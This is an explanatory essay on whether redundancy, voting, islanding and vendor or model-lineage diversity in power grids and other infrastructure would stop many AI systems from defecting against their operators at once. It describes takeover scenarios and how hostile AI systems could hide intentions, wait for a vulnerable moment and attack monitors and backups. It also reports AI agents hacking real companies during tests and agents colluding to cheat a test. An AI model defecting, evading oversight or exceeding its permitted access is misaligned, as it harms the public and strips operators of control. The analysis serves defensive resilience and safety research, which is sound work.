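# Whether resilience engineering against random failure would stop coordinated AI defection

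## The question and the scenario behind it

Resilience engineering is the practice of building power grids, banks, hospitals and armies so that they keep working, or recover quickly, when parts of them break. Most of its methods come from dealing with accidents such as storms, worn parts, software bugs and tired operators. As AI systems take over more work in these sectors, some AI safety researchers have raised the possibility of coordinated defection, in which many AI systems deliberately act against their operators at about the same time. It is an open question whether defences against accidents would stop this, or at least leave people able to recover.

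Suppose that AI systems decide from minute to minute which power stations run, route trains and container ships, move money between banks, and write the software for all three. They have done so for years, with fewer mistakes than the people before them. One winter evening, many of them stop obeying. Grid operators order a plant to start, and it stays off. Fuel for hospital generators sits in a depot because the freight system has sent the lorries elsewhere. Payments to repair contractors fail. Programmers try to fix the software, but their tools for writing and checking code run on the same AI models. Every sector's emergency plan assumes that the other sectors are working.

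### Where the worry comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a failure of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, training tries out huge numbers of variations of an AI system and keeps whatever performs well. A system that pursued influence for its own ends would also perform well, because good performance would lead developers to trust and deploy it. Developers therefore could not tell it apart by performance from a system that simply does the work. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

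In the early years of Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and appear harmless. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. People correct these failures, and if they are good at catching the small ones, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take burdensome precautions. Society grows more dependent on the systems until it could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". This changes the systems' incentives, because one that defects no longer has to expect people to restore order afterwards.

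Christiano expected the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response, the disturbance grows, and more systems fail, some deliberately and others because conditions no longer resemble those of their training. Frightened people make matters worse. A correlated automation failure therefore includes accompanying malfunctions as well as coordinated defection. It could also happen without bloodshed, if military leaders issue an order, nothing happens, and their response to the disobedience runs into the same problem. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand the cascade without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines. He did not examine particular defences one by one, so anyone who thinks the existing ones are better than he supposed can still challenge that conclusion.

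In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if AI systems coordinated against people, leaving aside why they might. His argument does not assume superhuman intelligence. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so on his rough estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies, or instances, for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The figures come from a simplified example with uncertain inputs. The risk to infrastructure also depends less on the number of instances than on where they work, because a few hundred in control rooms could do more harm than a million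 drafting marketing copy.

Karnofsky answered two objections that bear directly on resilience. The first is that people could switch off the servers. He granted that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he did not expect it to stop a large population of them. Switching off AI systems that run a grid or a payment network would also stop that service unless people could take the work back. The second objection is that many companies and governments will own AI systems, which will hold one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this balance of power does not help if the AI systems have aims that differ from people's and are willing to work together, because then only the total strength of each side matters. He also considers civilisation fairly robust, because it came through two world wars without seeming to come very close to collapse. However, the enemy in those wars was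 not already running essential services such as the railways.

Neither author treats the scenario as certain. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) said the probability of the outcomes he described was in the tens of percent, not "very likely". He also judged that people would probably have been all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned on them at the time of the talk. He was concerned about the trend, as AI systems became more capable and took over more of the world's work, including monitoring other AI systems.

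### Four defences and three kinds of failure

Operators of essential services have four ordinary defences against breakdown. Redundancy means having more components than a task needs, so the task can continue if some fail. Islanding means splitting a network into parts that can run alone, so trouble in one does not spread. Vendor diversity means buying the same function from several companies, so one company's bad product does not stop everything. Fallback means switching to a reduced or manual way of working when the normal system is unavailable, such as using paper charts on a hospital ward or dispatching by telephone.

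How much resilience measures help depends on the kind of failure. A hospital with two backup generators can face three kinds. In an independent failure, a fault in one component doesn't make a fault in another more likely, as when the starter battery of one generator dies. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a defect or face the same event, as when both generators stand in the same basement and it floods. An adversarial failure is one that an agent causes deliberately, as when a technician with a grudge disables both generators, leaves the status lights green, and waits for a night when the grid is down.

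The ward loses power in all three cases, but the remedy differs. A second generator works well against the dead battery because two independent faults seldom coincide. If each generator fails to start one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand. The second generator helps against the flood only if it stands on higher ground, and against the technician only if the technician has no key to it. Likewise, in AI safety, Dung and Mai (2025) observe that developers who trust no single safety technique combine several, and that the success of the combination depends on how correlated the techniques' failures are.

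Coordinated defection resembles both the flood and the technician. Instances of one model share their weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a hostile disposition in one is likely to be present in the rest, much as a manufacturing defect can affect a whole batch of pumps. Engineers know how to allow for bad batches, but AI instances can also choose their targets, so an estimate that treats defection as just another shared defect will be too low.

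### What an adversary adds

Accidents happen more or less at random, and systems can survive most combinations of faults. Suppose a network has 100 important sites and collapses only if one particular set of three fails. There are 161,700 ways to lose three sites out of 100, so a random loss of three hits the fatal set once in 161,700 times. An adversary that knows which set it is hits it every time. Preparing for the likely combinations and accepting the risk of the rest is sound practice for accidents, but it leaves the gap that an adversary looks for.

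Timing works in a similar way. If a grid runs close to its limits for 50 hours a year, a random fault has about one chance in 175 of falling in those hours, while an attacker can wait for them. The "heightened vulnerability" in Christiano's 2019 essay is the same idea applied to a whole society. In the later talk, he added that a war gives cover because it makes problems harder to notice and respond to.

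An adversary can also hide its intentions beforehand, which undermines the evidence reliability engineers depend on. They estimate how often a component will fail from its service record, which is reasonable for a pump. But an AI system waiting for its chance to defect would build up the same clean record as one with no such intention, so ten years of good behaviour would do little to tell them apart. Christiano and Karnofsky both expect AI systems to behave well most of the time before a defection. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when a discontented population mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees an opportunity to win together.

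Unlike a flood, an adversary can deliberately attack the defences themselves, including the alarms, the backups and whoever would make repairs. In his essay, Christiano uses "immune systems" to mean society's ways of finding and suppressing influence-seeking systems. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, these immune systems must also run on AI, and they may become influence-seeking themselves. Recovery is also harder than after an ordinary disaster, when the broken parts don't interfere with rebuilding. Christiano thinks that after a coordinated defection the hostile systems would still be there and people probably could not get rid of them.

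An adversary that acts on purpose has one weakness, which is that it may decide not to act. Christiano argues in his talk that one misbehaving AI system is not generally a problem, because the others would oppose it or help people correct it. Defecting is reasonable only for a system that expects the others to join in. This creates two stable states, as in a country before a coup. In one, every system obeys because it expects the rest to obey, and in the other, none does. The easier a joint takeover would be, the smaller the shock needed to tip the first state into the second. If that is right, good fallback plans and separable networks limit the damage and also make an attempt less likely, whereas spare generators don't reduce the chance of a storm.

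Organisations that expect deliberate enemies use different measures. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single actor can complete it. A design basis threat, used in nuclear security, is a written description of the adversary that a protection system must be able to defeat. Another measure, specific to AI, is lineage diversity, which means filling critical roles with models from different lineages. Models belong to the same lineage if they share weights or a base model, or if one was trained on another's outputs. Lineage diversity is stricter than vendor diversity, because two companies can sell products that run on the same model.

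### The test incidents of 2026

By late 2026, developers run very large numbers of AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision. Several have broken into real companies' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents involving Claude models, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller study, it also faulted the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task even where this could do harm. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the most serious incident because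 the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning.

Other developers had the same trouble. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, an outside security-testing firm. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular and apparently also because of a faulty set-up (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Three rival developers, each with its own models and staff, had much the same accident because they had hired the same supplier, which is a small-scale example of common-cause failure.

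These were separate incidents, not coordinated defection. Anthropic found that in every run a single instance worked alone, did not try to coordinate with others, concealed nothing and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. In one of the four incidents, separate runs of the same test attacked the same target, so instances of a model can go wrong in the same way without contact. The July incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes closest to an exception. Agents collaborated without permission, but they did so to cheat on a test, not to overthrow their operators.

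In the United States, soon after the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned in an August letter that gaps in testing rules could allow a future model to compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. It called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules would make it harder for a model under test to reach a control system from outside. They would do much less against coordinated defection, because the AI systems involved would already have been given the controls by their operators.

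## Redundancy and voting

Redundancy is the oldest defence against the failure of AI systems that are in control. Engineers often run three computers side by side and act on any answer that at least two of them give. This is a two-out-of-three vote, and each computer is a channel. More generally, a k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n channels work.

### The arithmetic of a vote

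Suppose that each channel gives a wrong answer with probability p, and that the failures are independent. The vote goes wrong if exactly two channels fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails while the remaining channel works with probability p²(1−p). All three fail with probability p³. The system therefore fails with probability

3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each channel has a probability p of failing, and p is one in a thousand, a majority vote among three channels fails about three times in a million, some 330 times less often than a single channel. A vote among five fails only if at least three channels do. There are ten ways to choose three channels from five, so the probability is roughly 10p³, or one in a hundred million. If p is above one half, voting makes failure more likely, because the majority is then usually wrong.

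All of this gain comes from multiplying p by itself, which is correct only if failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) thought independence was a reasonable assumption for physical faults, provided that the channels have separate casings and power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. They saw no similar grounds for assuming it in software, because programming errors come from human reasoning, and physical separation does not stop two programmers from making the same mistake. In their example, three versions of a program run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

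Testing cannot establish whether versions of a very reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is roughly a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures.

### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides a channel's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit every channel at once, and the rest hit one channel at a time. For a two-out-of-three vote, the probability of failure is then approximately

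βp + 3[(1−β)p]².

Suppose each of three channels fails with probability p = 0.001, and a share β = 0.1 of those failures come from causes common to all the channels. Common causes then make the vote fail one time in 10,000, and coincidental failures only 2.4 times in a million. The total failure rate is about 34 times that of independent channels. Going from three channels to five removes nearly all of the coincidences but none of the common-cause failures, so the failure rate falls by little more than 2%. With β at 0.1, no number of channels can make the system more than ten times as reliable as one channel. Even a tiny β matters when the channels are good. At p = 0.001, a β of 0.003 is enough to double the failure rate of a three-channel vote.

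If the three channels are instances of one AI model, β is close to 1 for any flaw in the weights that is triggered in all of them at once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make the same point about ordinary programs. Copying a program also copies its design faults, so all the copies fail together if they face the same demand. Identical copies can still help in some cases. The same review mentions a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely linked machines and survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular internal state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. Similarly, an odd input might confuse one AI instance but not another. A disposition to defect when an opportunity comes would be much more likely to affect every instance, because all of them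 can see a large enough opportunity.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

One remedy is to have different people write the program for each channel. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed this in the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. Separate teams work from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the results. Chen and Avizienis hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

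Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared every output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

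Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post on Shape of Code. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of the inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119, including two inputs on which eight failed. Three or more programs therefore failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected from their individual failure rates.

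The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Some came from gaps in the programmers' geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of the two cases. The programmer with the most real-time systems experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several faults that appeared in other programs.

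Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected strongly that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They considered the task too small, the testing too light and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They cited their own flight-control study, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

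Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also thought that counting identical faults missed the point. A vote fails when two programs are wrong on the same input, and they had found that this could happen through quite different faults in unrelated parts of the code. The six-language study had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Finally, a NASA study of 20 programs had also rejected independence, and its team included Kelly, one of the critics. (Knight was on it too.)

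Later evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, concluded that engineers cannot assume design faults are independent. But Bishop also explained why the interceptor task may be close to a worst case. The task combines many conditions with a logical "or", so a mistake in one condition shows only on inputs that make all the others false. Those inputs are the same for every program, so unrelated mistakes tend to appear together. Bishop also found that better specifications and testing had reduced the number of shared faults in more recent experiments, which supports part of the UCLA group's argument.

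Both sides' evidence shows that voting reduces failures. In the interceptor experiment, voting among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen more than 600-fold. In the NASA study, the average trio was only four times better than a single program, and in a later flight-control experiment it was about 13 times better.

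Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the old specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the agent system often made no difference. Voting among three programs helped here too, cutting the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. It worked well against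 the one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times, but the worst trios still failed 419 times because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A theory published the year before the interceptor experiment explains why people who never meet make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers, any of whom might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on x. If a project picks two of these programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

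P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Independence would give only (E[θ])², the average failure rate multiplied by itself. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of any real task.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that one input in a thousand is so hard that half of all programmers get it wrong, and that everyone gets the rest right. The average failure rate is 0.0005, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in four million. But even if the programmers don't coordinate, two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000 overall.

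Eckhardt and Lee calculated a milder case, using a hypothetical pattern of difficulty that they considered realistic. It took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions had failed independently. They also showed that adding versions can stop helping, because on an input that more than half of programmers get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. All these figures are averages over ordinary use, but an outside attacker who can choose the inputs can search for the one with the highest θ(x), where the vote gives the least protection.

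Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different populations, such as teams with different methods. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the difficulty of input x for each population, the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both populations, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This occasionally happens in real programs. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection software where one program always gave a 1 when it was wrong and the other always gave a 0, so they could never be wrong at the same time. For AI models, the formula implies that buying from different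 makers helps only to the extent that different inputs are hard for their models.

Making teams work differently also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Diversity would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing valued that communication because it helped catch errors in the requirements.

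### Replicas that lie

A hostile channel can do more damage than one that is simply wrong, because it can tell different things to different listeners. Suppose three computers keep a shared record of which power lines are live, and no trusted machine oversees them. Computer A tells B that a line is live and tells C that it is dead. When B and C compare notes, C says that A reported the line dead. B cannot tell whether A lied or C is lying about what A said.

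Computer scientists call such failures Byzantine, after a thought experiment about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance methods let honest replicas (computers doing the same job) agree despite a limited number of traitors. To tolerate f traitors, a group needs at least 3f + 1 replicas.

Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 replicas, and the reason is easiest to see in a network where messages may arrive late. The traitors might never answer, so a group of n replicas must be ready to act on n − f answers. But the missing answers may belong to honest replicas with slow connections, in which case the group has answers from all f traitors and only n − 2f honest replicas. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A simple voting device that everyone can trust lowers the requirement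 to 2f + 1, because every replica then has to give its answer to the same device. Since this depends on the device being trustworthy, there is good reason to keep AI out of it.

The Byzantine bound handles an adversary better than the earlier formulas do. It contains no p, and it limits only the number of traitors, who may coordinate, choose their moment and lie however they like. That limit can be reasonable for independent break-ins, because an attacker has to take over each replica separately. But replicas that run on the same model lineage may all defect at once, which would exceed the limit.

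A system of ten replicas can tolerate three traitors. If four replicas run on one lineage and three on each of two others, the defection of the largest lineage produces four traitors and breaks the guarantee. If two replicas run on each of five lineages, one lineage's defection produces only two traitors, and two lineages would have to defect to break the guarantee.

| Lineages among ten replicas | Traitors if the largest lineage defects | Lineage defections the group is sure to survive |
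|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 10 | 0 |
| Three (4/3/3) | 4 | 0 |
| Five (2/2/2/2/2) | 2 | 1 |
| Ten (one each) | 1 | 3 |

Adding replicas cannot protect a group with only three lineages if its largest lineage defects, because that lineage always holds at least a third of the replicas and the bound requires traitors to be fewer than a third. If the lineages are equal in size, the original rule applies to lineages instead of replicas. A group then needs at least 3F + 1 lineages to survive the defection of F, so it needs at least four to survive the defection of one. When the guarantee fails, the attackers may be able to stop the honest replicas from agreeing, or lead them to act on contradictory records, but the attackers do not automatically win.

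These methods also need answers that a machine can compare. In Bishop's example, two trains approach the same junction. Stopping either one is safe, so two correct programs can disagree, and the designers must add points where all versions agree on one choice. AI systems that draw up repair schedules or dispatch plans would disagree far more often, even when none is hostile. The looser the comparison has to be, the more room a hostile replica has to make its answer slightly worse without being detected.

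### Counting decisions to defect

In the voting formulas, p is a component's past failure rate. A system that is waiting to defect can have the same past failure rate as an honest one, but when it defects, p is 1 for every instance that takes part.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that a probabilistic approach is valid for security and that basic insights from reliability research apply there too. A probability can express how unsure people are about what an adversary will do. Suppose someone gives each lineage a 1% chance of defecting within a year. Three instances of one lineage then have a 1% chance of defecting together, and voting among them doesn't reduce this risk. With three lineages that decide independently, the chance that at least two defect falls to about three in 10,000.

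That smaller figure again comes from multiplying probabilities, which is harder to justify here than it was with the student programmers. If Christiano is right that an AI system has reason to defect only when it expects others to join, one lineage's defection makes the next more likely. There is also no service record from which to estimate the 1%. The probabilities can still help to compare designs, but they are too weak to support a claim that a system is safe.

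A more useful measure is the number of separate decisions to defect that the system can survive. A thousand instances of one model may amount to a single decision, in which case adding more instances gives no extra protection. The number also depends on whether the defectors want to force a bad order through or block a good one. If an order needs k approvals out of n, forcing one takes k defectors and blocking one takes n − k + 1. Two-out-of-three voting among three model lineages, with a trusted component counting the votes, therefore survives one decision to defect in both cases. If all three must agree, forcing a bad order takes three decisions, but a single lineage can block every order.

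Requiring agreement works well where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. A power grid has no equivalent safe state. In the scenario where power stations ignore the order to start, the attack consists of blocking action, so a rule that blocks action on disagreement would not prevent it. Requiring a human co-signature can add another decision that the attackers need in their favor, provided the person makes it without relying on the same AI.

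## Islanding and the structure of networks

A power grid can't simply stop when its controllers disagree, but its operators can use islanding as a late line of defence. The first is to run the grid with enough spare capacity that the loss of any one component doesn't overload another.

### Planning for the loss of one element

Under the N−1 criterion, a grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, must stay within its safe limits when any one of them fails. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other paths, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Operators therefore simulate the loss of each element. If a simulation shows an overload that they could not correct in time, they change the flows before anything fails.

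The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes the criterion EU law and sorts possible losses into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single element. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several elements from a common cause, such as two lines on the same pylons. An out-of-range contingency is the loss of several elements at once without a common cause. Operators must simulate ordinary contingencies and the exceptional ones that are likely or harmful enough, but need not simulate out-of-range ones.

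This makes sense for accidents, because unrelated faults seldom coincide. But an attacker who disables several unrelated sites creates the kind of event that the simulations leave out. The regulation covers attackers separately, requiring each operator to keep a confidential security plan against the physical and cyber threats its government specifies. In North America, *Standard TPL-001-4*, a planning rule from the grid reliability body NERC, also required planners to study extreme events. Its catch-all category covered events based on operating experience, which nobody has for coordinated defection.

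Planners cannot simulate every combination of failures. Engineers write N−k for the loss of k elements at once, and the number of cases grows very fast with k. A grid with 5,000 lines has 5,000 single losses, about 12.5 million pairs and about 21 billion sets of three.

### How a grid splits and rejoins

Islanding has four steps, and the first is to detect the disturbance. All the generators in a connected grid run in step, at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, so protective relays monitor it along with voltage and current. Next, circuit breakers disconnect the lines along a boundary. The best boundary is one that little power is crossing, because cutting that flow leaves a shortage on one side and a surplus on the other.

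Each island must then balance its own supply and demand within seconds. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated a simplified version of how automatic controls and operators do this. Generators first adjust their output by up to 10%. If there is still too much supply, the smallest generators shut down, and if there is too much demand, some customers lose power. An island that generates 900 megawatts (MW) and needs 1,000 could raise its output to 990 and would have to cut off 10 MW of demand. Finally, operators resynchronise the islands, matching frequency, voltage and the timing of the electrical waves before they close the breakers, since a mismatch could damage equipment.

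An island collapses if it cannot balance its own generation and demand. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power while the rest of the European grid kept running. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and the automatic defence plans did not stop it.

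Operators then used islands to recover. They started power stations that need no outside supply (a black start) and built small working grids around them. By 15:30, about three hours after the collapse, eight such islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Some early attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, but both countries had their transmission systems back within 16 hours.

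### Random and chosen losses

The damage to a network depends on which nodes fail as well as how many. Suppose a network of 1,000 nodes has ten hubs, each serving 99 other nodes, and a node loses service if it or its hub fails. Ten random failures remove about 2% of service on average, but about 90% of the time they miss every hub and remove only 1%. An attacker who disables the ten hubs removes all service.

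In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared random failures with the targeted removal of the best-connected nodes in two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, all nodes had roughly the same number of links, and removing the best-connected nodes first affected the distances between nodes about as much as removing nodes at random. The other kind was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links and a few had very many. When 5% of its nodes failed at random, the average path between the remaining nodes was no longer than before. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average path, and the network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes this way. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing only about 3% of its nodes, again with the best-connected removed first.

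Power grids are not scale-free, however. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure*, examined a model of the eastern North American grid with 41,228 nodes. Its best-connected node had 29 links, compared with 419 in a scale-free network of the same size. Results from scale-free networks therefore exaggerate how much a power grid depends on a few well-connected points.

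But a substation with few links can still carry a lot of power. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the transformers in the United States but carry 60–70% of its electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. Hines and his co-authors simulated cascading failures in 40 areas of the eastern grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes. Losing ten random nodes blacked out 20% of demand on average, while losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%. Choosing the targets made the damage three to four times worse, compared with 50 times in the example with ten hubs. Hines and his co-authors also found that a wiring diagram alone was a poor guide to the size of a particular blackout.

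### Searching for the worst attack

A more direct method is to compute the worst attack on a given grid. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, set this up as a contest with two moves:

max over x of (min over y of cost(x, y)).

The attacker moves first and chooses targets within a limited budget. The operator then redirects power, and cuts off customers where necessary, to keep the cost as low as possible. On a standard test grid with a demand of 2,850 MW, the worst attacks found with a budget of six people cut off 44–48% of demand. Protecting two substations roughly halved the energy that customers would lose before repairs were complete, so this kind of search also shows where a limited defence budget helps most.

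In *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) applied a faster method to a real regional grid in the United States, with over 5,000 nodes and a demand of about 70,000 MW. They found ten components whose loss would cut off nearly 8,400 MW, or 12% of demand. The search took about an hour on a laptop, so an adversary with the grid data would not need superhuman intelligence to do it. The worst targets depended on the attacker's aim. An attack designed for lasting harm deprived customers of nearly five times as much energy as the attack that caused the largest immediate loss.

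Both studies leave out cascades, which may be one reason a better-known estimate is so much worse. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished study by the US energy regulator. According to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014), the study found that losing as few as nine of the country's 55,000 substations could black out the whole country for months. Outsiders cannot check that result without the study's model. More recent research, such as *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026), includes the further failures that an attack sets off.

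The two studies by Salmeron, Wood and Baldick would underestimate an attack by the grid's own AI controllers. They limit the number of targets because an outside attacker needs people to reach each one, but an AI system that already runs a site needs nobody to reach it. They also treat generators as safe from direct attack, and the earlier study assumes that the control system is secure. Most importantly, they assume that a loyal operator then responds in the way that minimises the damage, which would not happen if the AI systems that compute and carry out the response had also defected.

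### Networks that depend on each other

A grid also needs communications to control it, and the communications need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other. When some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This splits the communication network, and the computers cut off from its main part stop working. The stations that depend on those computers then fail, which splits the power network further, and so on until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left working.

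A randomly wired network with an average of k links per node holds together as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. A coupled pair of such networks needs more than 2.4554/k. With four links per node, the single network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair after losing only 39%. The pair also fails with less warning, because about 31% of its nodes are still working just before the threshold and almost none just after it, while the working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

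Coupling also makes hubs a weakness against random failure, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) describes a follow-up study in which the collapse became gradual when fewer nodes depended on the other network. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) attributes Italy's national blackout of 2003 to a cascade between power and communications. In its analysis of the real Italian networks, total failure was hard to cause, though parts of the system were very vulnerable.

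A more realistic model can reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues joined a communication network to a model of the Polish grid that included the physics of power flow. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied how closely the two networks were connected. In two of their three versions, closer connection made the grid more robust, because the control centre could detect overloads and correct them before they spread. In the third, power equipment failed immediately whenever its communication link did, and closer connection made the grid less robust. Korkali and colleagues considered this version unrealistic because it departs from normal engineering practice.

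The benefit in the first two versions comes entirely from a control centre that acts to stop the cascade. None of the versions includes a control centre that acts to keep the cascade going. If one did, the same connections would carry harmful commands, and a grid with more equipment under central control would be easier to damage. An AI-run grid could therefore withstand storms better than an older grid but be more exposed to defection.

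### When every island has the same controller

Islanding protects a grid against failures that spread. Opening the breakers stops overloads and frequency swings at the island's boundary. If operators also separate the control networks, controllers in different islands can no longer exchange messages or commands, so a hostile controller in one island cannot direct those in another. But if every island runs on instances of the same AI model, a hostile disposition in that model would be in every controller from installation, and islanding would not contain it.

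Suppose a grid can split into ten islands, and each island's controller has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year. If the defections are independent, the chance that all ten islands fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten controllers share a disposition that determines whether they defect, the chance is 1%. Either way, an average of 0.1 islands are lost per year. The chance of losing at least one island is higher when defections are independent, at almost 10%, but other islands can nearly always help the one that fails. With a shared disposition, all ten fail together, so no island is left to help.

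As with voting, even a very unlikely shared cause is a bigger risk than all ten islands failing independently at the same time. If only a millionth of each island's 1% risk comes from a cause that affects all ten, the chance of losing them all is about one in 100 million.

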